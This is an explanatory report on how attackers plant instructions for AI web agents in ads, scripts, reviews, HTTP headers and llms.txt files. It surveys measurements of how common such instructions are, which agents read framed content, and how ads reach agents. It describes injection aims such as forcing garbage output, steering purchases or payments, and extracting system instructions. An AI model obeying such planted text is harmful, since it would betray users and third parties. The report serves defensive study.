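# How attackers reach AI agents through web content: advertisements, scripts, search results and user posts

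## What it means for an attacker to reach an AI agent

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages, and often acts on them, to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing products, filling in forms, booking appointments or gathering material for reports. Many parties write parts of the pages that an agent reads, so an attacker does not need access to the agent, its developer or its user. Getting text onto a page that the agent will visit may be enough. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone places text in content that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow it as an instruction.

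Suppose a user asks an agent to find the lowest price for a coffee grinder. The agent runs a search, opens a shop's product page, notes the price and delivery terms, and moves on to the next shop. The shop wrote the product description, and customers wrote the reviews beneath it. Advertisers supplied the banners, usually through an automatic auction in which the shop does not look at each ad. Other companies supplied scripts, small programs that measure traffic or run a chat window and can add or change text after the page arrives. On a marketplace, independent sellers also write listings. The search engine determined which shops the agent saw first.

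These parties and systems make up the page's content supply chain. *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use* (Anthropic, 2025) gives much the same list from the developer's side, counting every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible route for an attack.

First-party content comes from the site's operator, and third-party content is material on the same page from anyone else. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions, divides third-party content into contributions that a platform hosts, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and user interactions, such as comments. This division helps a defender identify who could have refused the text and who can take it down.

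Browsers enforce a basic security rule called the same-origin policy, which stops content from one web origin (roughly, one site address) from reading or altering content from another. An ad often sits in an embedded frame, a small page within the page, and comes from a different origin, so the browser can tell it apart from the site's own content. A review comes from the shop's own server and has the same origin as the price. A filter that works by origin can therefore block the ad but not the review.

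### The main kinds of web agent

Most web agents work through the same cycle. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 research papers and 68 open-source projects, divides it into four stages: the agent interprets the user's goal, perceives the page, plans what to do next, and executes an action such as a click. It then looks at the result and repeats the cycle. A planted instruction enters when the agent perceives the page, and it has an effect only if it changes the agent's plan and the agent can carry out the new plan.

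Browser agents run the whole cycle inside a browser, often one in which the user is already logged in to shops, email or a bank. They can click, type and sometimes buy, so a successful injection against them can do the most direct damage. Search assistants, such as the web-search features of chatbots, fetch several pages and write an answer. An attacker who reaches one can distort a recommendation, though the assistant usually cannot place an order. Crawlers collect pages in bulk for an index, a dataset or a price monitor. No user watches them, and any damage appears later, in whatever uses the data.

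Other agents call outside tools and may never open the page. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (2026) covers WebMCP, which lets websites offer structured tools to agents. It warns that a tool on an otherwise trustworthy site can return third-party data, such as user comments, that contains malicious instructions. The coffee grinder's reviews could reach an agent this way even if the agent requested only product data from the shop. These kinds of agent overlap, since one product may search, browse and call tools within a single task.

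### Why a model can mistake page text for an instruction

The weakness comes from the way an agent assembles its input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, set it out formally. Let *x* be the user's task, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on the pages the agent observes, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on its actions. By step *t* the agent has a history

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}

and it computes its next action from that history: *a*ₜ = *A*(*h*ₜ). The user's request and the text of every page sit in the same history. Nothing in the form of *A* gives *x* authority over the *o* terms. The model has to work out from the text itself which parts are orders and which are material to read, and a page whose author writes in the style of an order competes with the user.

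Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is a command, so the database never executes the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models offer no place for such a barrier, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. In the post's example, a job candidate adds a line to a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can manipulate it into using powers the attacker lacks.

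Developers try to mark the difference by labeling parts of the input with roles. Web pages arrive under a role for tool results, which carries less authority than the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) argues that injections still work because models can treat low-privilege text as though it came from a more privileged role. It finds that this confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds.

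How serious this is depends on what one expects from a defence. David C thinks it quite possible that programmers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and Google's guidance likewise rules out a guarantee of safety inside the model. Training and labelling still make an agent less likely to obey injected instructions, and many current models refuse crude attempts. The remaining success rate varies with the model, the wording and the surrounding software, and researchers have to measure it.

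### The form in which a page reaches the model

A page representation is the form in which a page reaches the model. HTML, the code behind the page, includes text that a human visitor may never see. Plain text keeps the words without the layout. A screenshot shows what a person would see at that moment. An accessibility tree is a compact outline that browsers maintain for screen readers, with an entry for each heading, link, button or field. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field that took more than 100 lines of HTML needed only a few lines in the tree. The tree's quality depends on the site's markup, and many sites fall short of accessibility standards.

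Among the 68 projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, 67.7% used a structured text form and 39.8% used screenshots or rendered layouts, with some supporting both. The choice affects what an agent takes in and when. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button lower down the page, while one that reads the page's code may have access to it from the start. The same applies to a review at the bottom of the coffee grinder's page. But if an ad is a picture with words in it, a screenshot captures words that may be missing from the page's text.

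Embedded frames make an even larger difference to advertising. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) built test pages and tried seven browsers with built-in or added agents, one of them in two modes, in late January and early February 2026. The results below cover what each agent read when it was asked about a page.

| Agent | Frames from other sites | Off-screen text inside those frames | Hidden page elements |
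|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | Not applicable | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Not applicable | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | Not applicable | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | No |

An ad in a frame could reach four of the eight configurations, including either the ordinary or the Agent mode of the Atlas browser, but not both. Ordinary page text reached all eight, even when it lay outside the visible area. At least among these products, a text review on the shop's own page therefore reaches an agent more reliably than a framed ad does.

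The table records behaviour, which can change. Firefox's agent received no frame content because of how Mozilla built the feature, which is a firm limit. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in early trials but not in the final ones, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspected that the model could still receive the text but was not using it. Defenders can rely much less on that kind of limit.

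Google's plans for Chrome also differ from what the tests found. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that withholds frames unrelated to the user's task, including ads, from the model. Parker adds that Google first shipped a simpler version, which may be why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other sites a few weeks later. Anyone who relies on such a filter should test the installed version.

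### Four events between a planted instruction and harm

Reports on this subject often fail to distinguish four events: hostile content exists on the web, an agent loads it, the model acts on it, and someone suffers harm. Loading means that the text enters the model's input, not just that the browser downloads it. Each event can happen without the next, and an assessment of exposure has to consider them in that order.

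The first is the easiest to observe and the weakest evidence of danger. Google's threat intelligence teams (2026) searched a large public archive of web pages for planted instructions and found many pranks, experiments, attempts at self-promotion and notices meant to keep AI systems away, but few advanced attacks. AI systems may never have read some of those pages.

Exposure is how often hostile content appears in what an agent reads, whether or not the agent acts on it. It depends on which pages the agent visits, which ads and reviews they carry at the time, how the pages are represented to the agent, and whether the user is logged in. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, every agent could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, including personal content, so a crawler without an account does not reliably show what a browser agent will encounter.

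A model's compliance rate is the share of trials in which it follows a planted instruction. A low rate can mislead, because an agent that cannot use a shop's checkout will also fail to make the purchase an attacker wants, and a careless test would record that failure as resistance. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each attack with a harmless task requiring the same steps, and credited an agent with resisting an attack only if it could complete the harmless task. How to interpret a rate also depends on the test conditions. Khodayari and colleagues measured whether models followed planted instructions while summarising a page, and they state that their figures do not measure the compromise of complete agents.

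The harm from an attack depends on what the agent can do and who is affected. A browser that requires confirmation before a payment may stop a purchase even after the model has complied with the attacker. But asking the user may not help when the harm falls on someone else. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks in OneStopMarket, a working mock shop from the WebArena test environment. They distinguished harm to the user, to sellers and to the platform, and limited their main attacks to content that reviewers and sellers can control. They scored separately whether the attacker's aim succeeded and whether the user's task suffered. A planted review might steer an agent to a perfectly acceptable grinder, so that the buyer has no complaint but a competing seller loses a sale. An attack can also harm the user by derailing the task, even if the agent doesn't do what the attacker wanted.

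Researchers and vendors can disagree about which event a report of an attack must demonstrate. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed on their own test pages that ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode could carry information in either direction between a page and a frame from another site. OpenAI declined their report, which examined what could follow a successful prompt injection, because it lacked a full end-to-end attack that included the injection itself.

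Because each event depends on the one before, their rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile text enters an agent's input once in 10,000 page reads and that the model follows such text one time in 50. The agent then acts on hostile text once in 500,000 reads, and harm is rarer still if some of those actions have no effect. The calculation holds only if both rates describe the same kind of text and the same kind of agent. For example, multiplying the frequency of crude pranks by the success rate of attacks that specialists refined in a laboratory would not give the correct rate for either.

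### What "at scale" means

An attack can reach many agents in two ways. One placement may put it on many pages, as when an ad runs across thousands of sites, a script supplier serves the same file to all its customers, or an operator adds a line to the template behind every page of a site. Or many agents may visit a single page because it ranks high for a common search or describes a product that many people ask about. A single visit by a crawler may also put the page's text into an index that serves many later users. Parker calls user posts on social media and content delivered through ads "broad-reach vectors", and Google's automated testing of Chrome prioritises defences against them.

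A page count alone can hide how many hosts carry a planted text, a host being roughly one website address. In the data that Khodayari and colleagues collected, one recurring text appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. Two operators could remove the first, but removing the second might take a thousand. Neither count shows how many agents visited the pages. Text planted on a million pages that only people visit reaches no agents, and an ad in a frame does not reach agents that do not read frames.

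## Finding out which instructions are already planted on the web

Researchers look for planted instructions by searching stored copies of web pages for phrases that such instructions tend to contain. Most have used Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. These searches are only a starting point for estimating agents' exposure, because they can't show which pages agents load.

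### The most detailed count

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed count of planted instructions in April 2026. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They looked for 3,963 phrases because running a machine-learning classifier over that many pages would have cost too much. The list combined phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations with reworded versions of them. The search took about four weeks with 50 processes running in parallel.

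The search matched 27,860 passages, more than half of them harmless. Tutorials, news stories and software documentation contain the same phrases because they explain the attack. To filter these out, the researchers grouped similar matches, inspected a random sample of 1,000 to learn which kinds of page cause false alarms, and opened representative pages in a browser. They then reviewed the unresolved cases individually. A passage counted only if it worked as an instruction to an AI system, not as a quotation or an explanation.

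That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 carried at least one.

Of the 12,075 instructions, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. The researchers assumed that every match in a header was genuine and did not review these matches individually, because the phrases have no ordinary use there. The assumption is reasonable, but 45% of the total depends on it. Many agents read only a page's text or a screenshot and never receive the headers, so at most about 6,700 of the instructions could reach them.

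### Why the headline figure has no denominator

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, alongside the 1.2 billion web addresses. Dividing one by the other would give the wrong rate.

The extra instructions came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Khodayari and colleagues searched both for the same phrases and received only matching responses. There were 3,346 of these, and 3,312 passed validation. Because the searches did not show how many pages without planted instructions the two services held, adding these results to the Common Crawl count increases the number of cases but not the number of pages surveyed. A rate calculated from the combined figures would therefore be too high.

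The mistake would raise the page rate by about a fifth, from 8.1 to 9.8 per million, but it would raise the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042, making the problem look seven times as widespread. Of the 1,018 hosts with the recurring text, at least 733 came from the targeted searches, since Common Crawl supplied only 285 hosts in total.

The targeted results are still useful for describing what planted instructions try to do, and the researchers used the combined set to do this. The two services also reach servers that no other page links to, which Common Crawl may miss.

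### Who placed the instructions

For the Common Crawl pages, the researchers worked out who had supplied each text.

| Who supplied the text | Planted instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors to content that a platform hosts, such as job postings | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

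Site operators, who can cover a whole site with one change, placed an average of 54 instructions per host, while users placed fewer than three. Instructions in user comments made up only 1.8% of all instructions but appeared on 28% of the hosts. Adding the 25 platforms brings the number of hosts where an outsider got an instruction published to 106, more than a third of the total.

Defenders can learn more about the content supply chain from those 106 hosts. An operator who plants text on its own site needs no access to anyone else's, and an agent can avoid that text by avoiding the site. But an instruction in a job posting or a comment can reach an agent on a site that the user trusts. The 2,124 instructions in hosted content may have come from many separate contributors, but 25 platform operators could remove them all.

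The classification has no category for advertisers or script suppliers, so the table does not show how often those two channels carry planted instructions.

### What the instructions try to achieve

Two researchers read clusters of similar texts in the combined set and gave each cluster one or more labels for its aim.

| Aim | Planted instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
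| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or system instructions | 13 | 10 |

The counts add up to more than 15,387 because the labels overlap. The overlap matters for the largest category, which Khodayari and colleagues classify as offensive. Of its 8,894 texts, 8,469 are meant to make a model produce meaningless output. Such a text might come from a vandal or from a writer who objects to companies scraping their essays. One of the paper's examples combines an objection to AI training with a request for useless output. The researchers conclude that the main conflict is between content owners and the companies that scrape their content.

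Someone who uses an agent to shop has more reason to worry about the promotional texts, which make up about 10% of the combined set. The largest group, 1,040 texts, promotes content or products, while 542 tell a model to cite a particular source and 502 ask for favourable reviews. Attempts at direct damage are rarer. The researchers found 157 texts containing commands that could harm a computer or database if an agent ran them, and only 13 that sought data.

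Most of the texts are copies or near-copies. After replacing details such as numbers, the researchers reduced the set to 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instructions. A filter that recognises a few dozen templates would therefore catch nearly everything in the set. But it might catch little of what the search missed, because an attacker who writes a new text for each target leaves no template to find.

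### How long they last and where they appear

The researchers checked older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive to see how long the pages had contained planted instructions. Among pages with a copy from about three months before the October 2025 snapshot, 93% already contained one. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at twelve.

These figures make planted instructions look more durable than they are. A snapshot is much more likely to include a text that stays online for two years than one that disappears after a week, so the pages in the study were mostly long-lived. In January 2026 the researchers loaded the pages that had carried an instruction in ordinary page elements, and the instruction was gone from 34% of them, for reasons that included closed listings and changed forms. This group excludes headers and includes pages from the targeted searches, so the two sets of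 figures are not directly comparable. But outsiders write in listings and posts, so the 34% figure is probably the better guide to how fast their texts come and go. At that rate, a blocklist of known pages would go out of date within months.

Khodayari and colleagues ranked domains by popularity using the Tranco list and found lower rates of planted instructions among the top 10,000, whatever the topic. Rates rose sharply beyond the 100,000th place. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should therefore meet fewer than the average of 8 affected pages per million. Shopping sites, job listings, web hosts and phone companies were partial exceptions, with raised rates even in some of the more popular ranks. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

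### Google's trend and Unit 42's telemetry

In April 2026, Google repeated one search on several Common Crawl snapshots to see whether the number of planted instructions was growing. Its researchers matched known phrases, used the Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the surrounding page, and reviewed the results by hand. The malicious category, which covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

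The 32% rise is hard to use because Google did not publish the counts behind it. It could mean an increase from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, and the researchers did not say in the post whether they adjusted for this. They found many pranks and experiments, but the most polished example was a promotional text that an automated search-marketing tool had apparently generated.

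The security company Palo Alto Networks reached a more alarming conclusion a month earlier. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by its threat research team, Unit 42, draws on data from the company's security work and describes attackers as actively using planted instructions as weapons. Its most striking case is a scam page for "military glasses" that contains 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The target was an automated ad reviewer, not a shopper's agent, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer.

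Unit 42 reports percentages but not total counts. The most common aim was making a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The team rates each case's severity by what would happen if a model obeyed, so a crude demand to delete a database counts as critical even if no current agent would act on it. This choice explains much of the difference in tone between Unit 42 and Google, which found similar demands for destruction but judged them unlikely to succeed and treated them as a sign of low sophistication.

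Reports of individual cases suggest that more serious attackers usually want money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one planted text that sets out a complete PayPal transaction for agents able to make payments, and another that tries to direct money to a donation link. Unit 42 had also found pages that target PayPal payments and donations, so the two reports may cover some of the same pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites that try to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, though such a site needs a search result or a link to bring agents to it. Criminal tools for prompt injection also exist, according to press reports from August 2026. None of these reports is enough to estimate how common such attacks are.

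### Scans of headers and llms.txt files

Two later sets of scans looked at places where a site can address AI systems without changing what human visitors see. Andrews (2026) wrote *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* for Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The paper examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, and found 7,959 sites that sent at least one header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers only pointed the agent to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

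The count depends heavily on the definition. Counting every header addressed to an AI system gives 7,959, which is 265 times the 30 found by counting only attempts to give it orders. Automated detection has the same problem. Andrews calculated that a detector relying on header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites.

Researchers have also looked for planted instructions in llms.txt, a file in which a site can offer language models a short guide to its pages. In a scan published on 13 October 2026, Signals Corps read the responses of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files. Its phrase search put ten in the most severe category, but when the researchers read them, only four were genuine matches: one security researcher's labelled test and three jokes or provocations.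 Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as requests to recommend the company's product, and 3,793 gave mild guidance about which pages to read.

Instructions in these files may reach hardly anyone. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used traffic data from the marketing software company Ahrefs and found that 97% of the llms.txt files on the sites it covered received no requests in May 2026. However, one supplier's wording can appear on hundreds of thousands of sites whose owners may never have read it. Common Crawl traced 68% of the files it examined to templates, and one website builder, Wix, produced 41%.

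### Where the counts disagree

| Scan | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of the October 2025 snapshot | 9,676 pages on 285 hosts |
| Google | Several snapshots, November 2025 to February 2026 | Malicious category up 32%; no counts |
| Unit 42 | The company's own telemetry | Shares by aim and placement; no totals |
| Andrews | Headers in a tenth of the September 2026 snapshot | 30 sites |
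| Signals Corps, second scan | llms.txt responses from 113,457 sites | 2 sites |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | 4 files |

Some of the disagreements disappear after adjusting for sample size. Andrews searched a little under a fifth as many responses as Khodayari and colleagues did in their earlier study. Scaling her 30 sites up to the same number of responses gives about 166, while Khodayari and colleagues found instructions from site operators, in headers or elsewhere, on 179 hosts. The scaling errs on the high side, since a large site would show up even in a small sample, and a "site" is not quite the same as a "host". Still, the figures are close enough that they give no clear sign that header instructions spread quickly in the eleven months between the two snapshots.

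The llms.txt results are also compatible. One scan found about 7 genuine cases per million files and the other found about 18 per million sites, but these rates are based on only four and two cases, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims in Unit 42's telemetry, while commands that could damage a system made up 1% in the data from Khodayari and colleagues. Different definitions do not explain the gap, because adding every text that tells a model to alter itself still leaves the academic share below 3%. The two sources also differ on how many instructions people can see. Unit 42 classed 37.8% as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of theirs in parts of a response that browsers never display. This is partly because Unit 42 does not list headers among its delivery methods. But even among the instructions in ordinary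 page elements that were still online in January 2026, a human visitor could see only 8%.

The remaining explanation is that the two groups looked at different pages. A security company's data probably lean towards sites that already seem suspicious, while an archive collects whatever its crawler finds. Without totals from Unit 42, nobody outside the company can test this. The archive count is the safer basis for estimating how often an agent meets planted text, because we know how many pages were checked. The telemetry is more useful as a list of what attackers have tried.

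### What a search of an archive misses

Every count taken from Common Crawl is a lower bound, and the largest known gap is social media. Google explains that the crawler skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most posts on networks such as Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google's researchers have seen planted instructions on social media but left them for a separate study. In the academic count, the small share of instructions that came from users therefore reflects comments on open blogs and forums, and the share across the whole web could be much higher.

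A server can also send one page to an AI agent and another to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues note that Common Crawl would not record an instruction that a site shows only to particular agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers already record whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. This does not show that any of them sent the crawler a different page. To check an important site, a defender would have to request the same page as an ordinary browser and as an agent, and compare the two.

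Instructions with unfamiliar wording are harder to allow for, because missing them distorts estimates of how sophisticated planted instructions are as well as how many there are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found openly tell the model to abandon its task, but they searched for phrases that do that. Their search would rarely match text that steers a model more subtly, uses a language other than English or sits inside an image. Google also began with known phrases, so its finding that attempts were unsophisticated has the same weakness. Both studies are good evidence that crude attempts are common among the texts a phrase search can find, but much weaker evidence that skilled attempts are rare.

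Common Crawl also loses a smaller amount of content by cutting off responses at 5 MiB, its limit since March 2025, so a search would miss anything past that point on a very long page.

Whether the archive contains advertisements and text added by scripts depends on whether its crawler runs scripts. A crawler that stores only what the server first sends would record the space reserved for an ad but miss the ad. Google describes the archive as mostly static websites, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it holds little of this material. Unit 42 has seen planted instructions that scripts add after a page loads, and a crawler that does not run scripts would miss these. Khodayari and colleagues did load pages in a working browser, but only pages whose stored copy had already matched a phrase, so this step could not find an instruction that arrived with an ad on any other page.

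## Tracing how advertisements get to an agent

Ad companies usually choose an ad only after a visitor opens the page. To assess ads as an attack channel, we therefore have to trace an ad from the advertiser to the page, and then check whether it enters the model's input.

### From the advertiser to the page

Suppose a coffee grinder manufacturer wants to advertise on news sites. It uses a buying platform, a company that buys ad space for many advertisers, and gives it the ad, the address the ad links to, a budget and a description of likely customers. The manufacturer usually does not choose the individual pages where the ad appears.

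When someone opens an article, a script on the page requests an ad for an empty space. A selling platform working for the publisher offers the space on one or more ad exchanges, which are marketplaces for ad space. Each exchange sends out a bid request, a short message describing the page, the space and the visitor's browser. Buying platforms reply with bids within a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad loads, often in a frame from another site. The industry calls each showing of an ad an impression.

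| Party | What it can inspect | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buying platform | The advertiser's account, the ad and the page it links to | Who is behind an account that an agency or reseller runs |
| Selling platform or exchange | The ad, the declared advertiser and the companies bidding | The advertiser's account and payment details |
| Publisher | Ads that have appeared, and reports from any scanning service it uses | Each ad before a visitor's browser loads it |
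| Browser or agent | The finished ad and the addresses it loads from | Who paid for it |

The buying platform can check an ad before anyone sees it. But the ad may load from a server the platform does not control, and its content can change after the check. The page's publisher is among the last to see the ad.

Resale of ad space makes an ad's source harder to trace. An exchange can offer space that it obtained from another exchange, and an ad network can buy space on behalf of smaller agencies. Each company deals with its immediate partners and may know little about anyone further along the chain. Many publishers list the companies allowed to sell their space in a public file called ads.txt, and a bid request can include a list of the resellers it has passed through. These records mainly help buyers check where their money goes, and are much less useful to a publisher trying to learn who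 is behind an ad. A publisher that finds a hostile ad may have to question several companies before one of them can name the advertiser.

Search engines, social networks and online marketplaces often sell the ads on their own pages, so a single company can inspect the advertiser's account, the ad and its placement. If the ad comes from the site's own server, a filter based on origin will not catch it. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports October 2026 data from HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic, in which 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages. Many shops sell sponsored listings on such pages, so an agent that shops may encounter more of these than framed banners, although the data does not show how many of the pages carried either.

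### Whether the browser requests an ad

An auction starts only if the visitor's software requests an ad. According to *IAB compliance*, a help page for Google's Ad Manager, a browser that cannot run JavaScript makes no ad request and receives no ad. A crawler or search assistant that downloads only a page's initial code therefore doesn't receive these ads. A browser agent runs the page's scripts, so it starts the auction.

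Ad-blocking software can stop the request too. The Brave browser blocks many third-party ads by default, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that its agent did not read frames from other sites, so a framed ad would reach the agent only if both protections failed. Ad blockers rely largely on lists of known advertising addresses, so they are less effective against ads from a site's own server.

Some sites may block agents altogether. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that domains joining its service from 15 September 2026 would by default block agents on pages that display ads. In its documentation, Cloudflare classes both chat assistants that fetch pages and systems that operate a browser as agents. A blocked agent avoids the page's ads but also cannot read the article. The default does not cover domains that joined earlier, and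 it can only affect agents that Cloudflare recognises.

### Whether ad companies filter out agents

Advertisers generally pay to reach people, so ad companies classify automated visits as invalid traffic. They call the traffic "general" if the software declares itself or is easy to identify, and "sophisticated" if it hides what it is. The Media Rating Council, a US body that sets standards for measuring audiences, counts crawling as invalid even when nobody intends fraud.

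An ad can still appear on the page when a visit is classified as invalid. According to Google's *Invalid clicks*, the company removes invalid clicks from an advertiser's statistics and bill, sometimes by issuing a credit later. The ad has already appeared by then. Adalytics, which investigates online advertising, found that ad systems had delivered video ads for companies including Lego, Mercedes-Benz and Visa to bots running in Google's data centres, even though the bots had identified themselves as bots. This does not mean that a language model read anything in the ads.

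*Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026), HUMAN's own account, is more reassuring. It reports that the company sees tens of millions of AI-associated bid requests a week and filters all of them as general invalid traffic. That can only include the requests HUMAN recognised. The post also doesn't specify whether the filter acts before the auction, when it could prevent an ad from loading, or afterwards, when it would only correct the count.

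Agents that run on a user's own computer are the hardest to recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that a browsing agent can run in the cloud or locally, through a browser extension or a dedicated AI browser. A local agent often shares its user's internet address, and Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that the newest AI browsers are indistinguishable from people in a site's logs. Filtering would also be most useful for these agents, because they run ad scripts and may have access to the user's accounts.

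Two people in the industry have said directly that agents receive ads. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, told Digiday that ad systems serve ads in ChatGPT's agent mode. In MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*, a fraud researcher at the ad-verification company DoubleVerify said that shopping agents take in ads in a few cases, whether or not the user is aware of it. Both companies sell services for dealing with agent traffic, and neither person gave a figure for how often agents receive ads.

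A reliable delivery rate would not show whether the ad's text enters the model's input. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests help show this for some agents, but they did not include Meta's Muse, which sent 59% of agent requests in the October data that Rijo reports. Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. Perplexity's Comet, which did read frames from other sites in the tests, sent only 3.6%. We would therefore learn more about overall exposure by testing whether Muse reads framed ads than from any single result in the earlier table.

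Ad companies may also filter less in future. In November 2025, DoubleVerify announced its service to help advertisers count ads shown to legitimate agents instead of excluding them all. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agent visits on a person's behalf as a grey area. The council expects to complete new standards in phases through early 2027. If ads shown during those visits come to count as valid impressions, advertisers will have a reason to pay for them.

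For now, however, some advertisers are avoiding traffic that may come from agents. Digiday describes a mid-sized buyer that stopped all its advertising on the news site Salon after a verification company reported a spike in invalid traffic, which Salon's adviser attributed to agents. An executive at Raptive, which manages advertising for many publishers, looked for such traffic and found too little to worry about.

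### Ads sold to reach agents

The magazine Time sells ads meant for AI systems. It gives approved agents a simplified, text-only version of each page, and on 28 July 2026 it began placing ads in those versions. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. Time has approved about 70 agents, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

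These ads avoid most of the obstacles that stop an ordinary banner, because they need no script, frame or image and arrive in the same text as the article. They also take a much shorter route from advertiser to page. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how the advertising company Mobian turns a client's brief into questions and answers, which people review and the client approves. Each page carries one ad, under a "sponsored content" label that names the client. An outsider would find it harder to get a planted instruction through this process than through an automatic auction, but agents could easily read any that got through.

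Within two weeks Perplexity had blocked the ads from influencing its search index and agents. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the company would not explain how it did so. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, replied that labelled text is the most transparent way to present an ad to a crawler. But an AI system can drop the word "sponsored" when it repeats an advertiser's claim, so that the claim looks to the user like a fact from Time's reporting.

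Howard also argues that showing an ad to an agent may be worth more than showing it to a human, because AI companies store what they collect. His evidence is that some Time articles receive more visits from AI services than citations in those services' answers. This is weak evidence, because incomplete counting of citations would produce the same pattern. But if he is right, an ad could influence answers long after the agent's visit.

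### Whether agents notice ordinary ads

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of the Austrian news site tt.com and filled it with banners, videos, coupons and subscription offers. They ran ten tasks ten times each with agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a total of 300 baseline trials across the three models. These agents worked mainly from the page's code. The researchers also tried OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots.

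Most of the click counts come from tasks where the user wanted a subscription or a chance to enter a contest, and the ads were for the site's own subscriptions. In 120 runs, the three code-based agents clicked a strip at the bottom of the screen 79 times and a link in the page header 40 times. In the remaining run, the agent entered the subscription page's address directly. None clicked the side banners, which were images inside links.

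When the researchers added a real page button to the side banners, the agents clicked them in 19 of 30 runs. When they instead added descriptive text to the page's code, one version got clicks in 29 of 30 runs and another got none. Operator ignored the side banners in every version it was shown. So for the code-based agents, how an ad was built mattered more than how it looked.

An ad's position on the page also affected whether agents found it. No agent retrieved a special offer one screen below the top unless the prompt asked for discount codes. With that prompt, Claude found the offer in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. None of the agents reached a coupon on the tenth page of a continuously loading feed. Many ads on a long page may therefore never reach agents like these, even when the browser is ready to load them.

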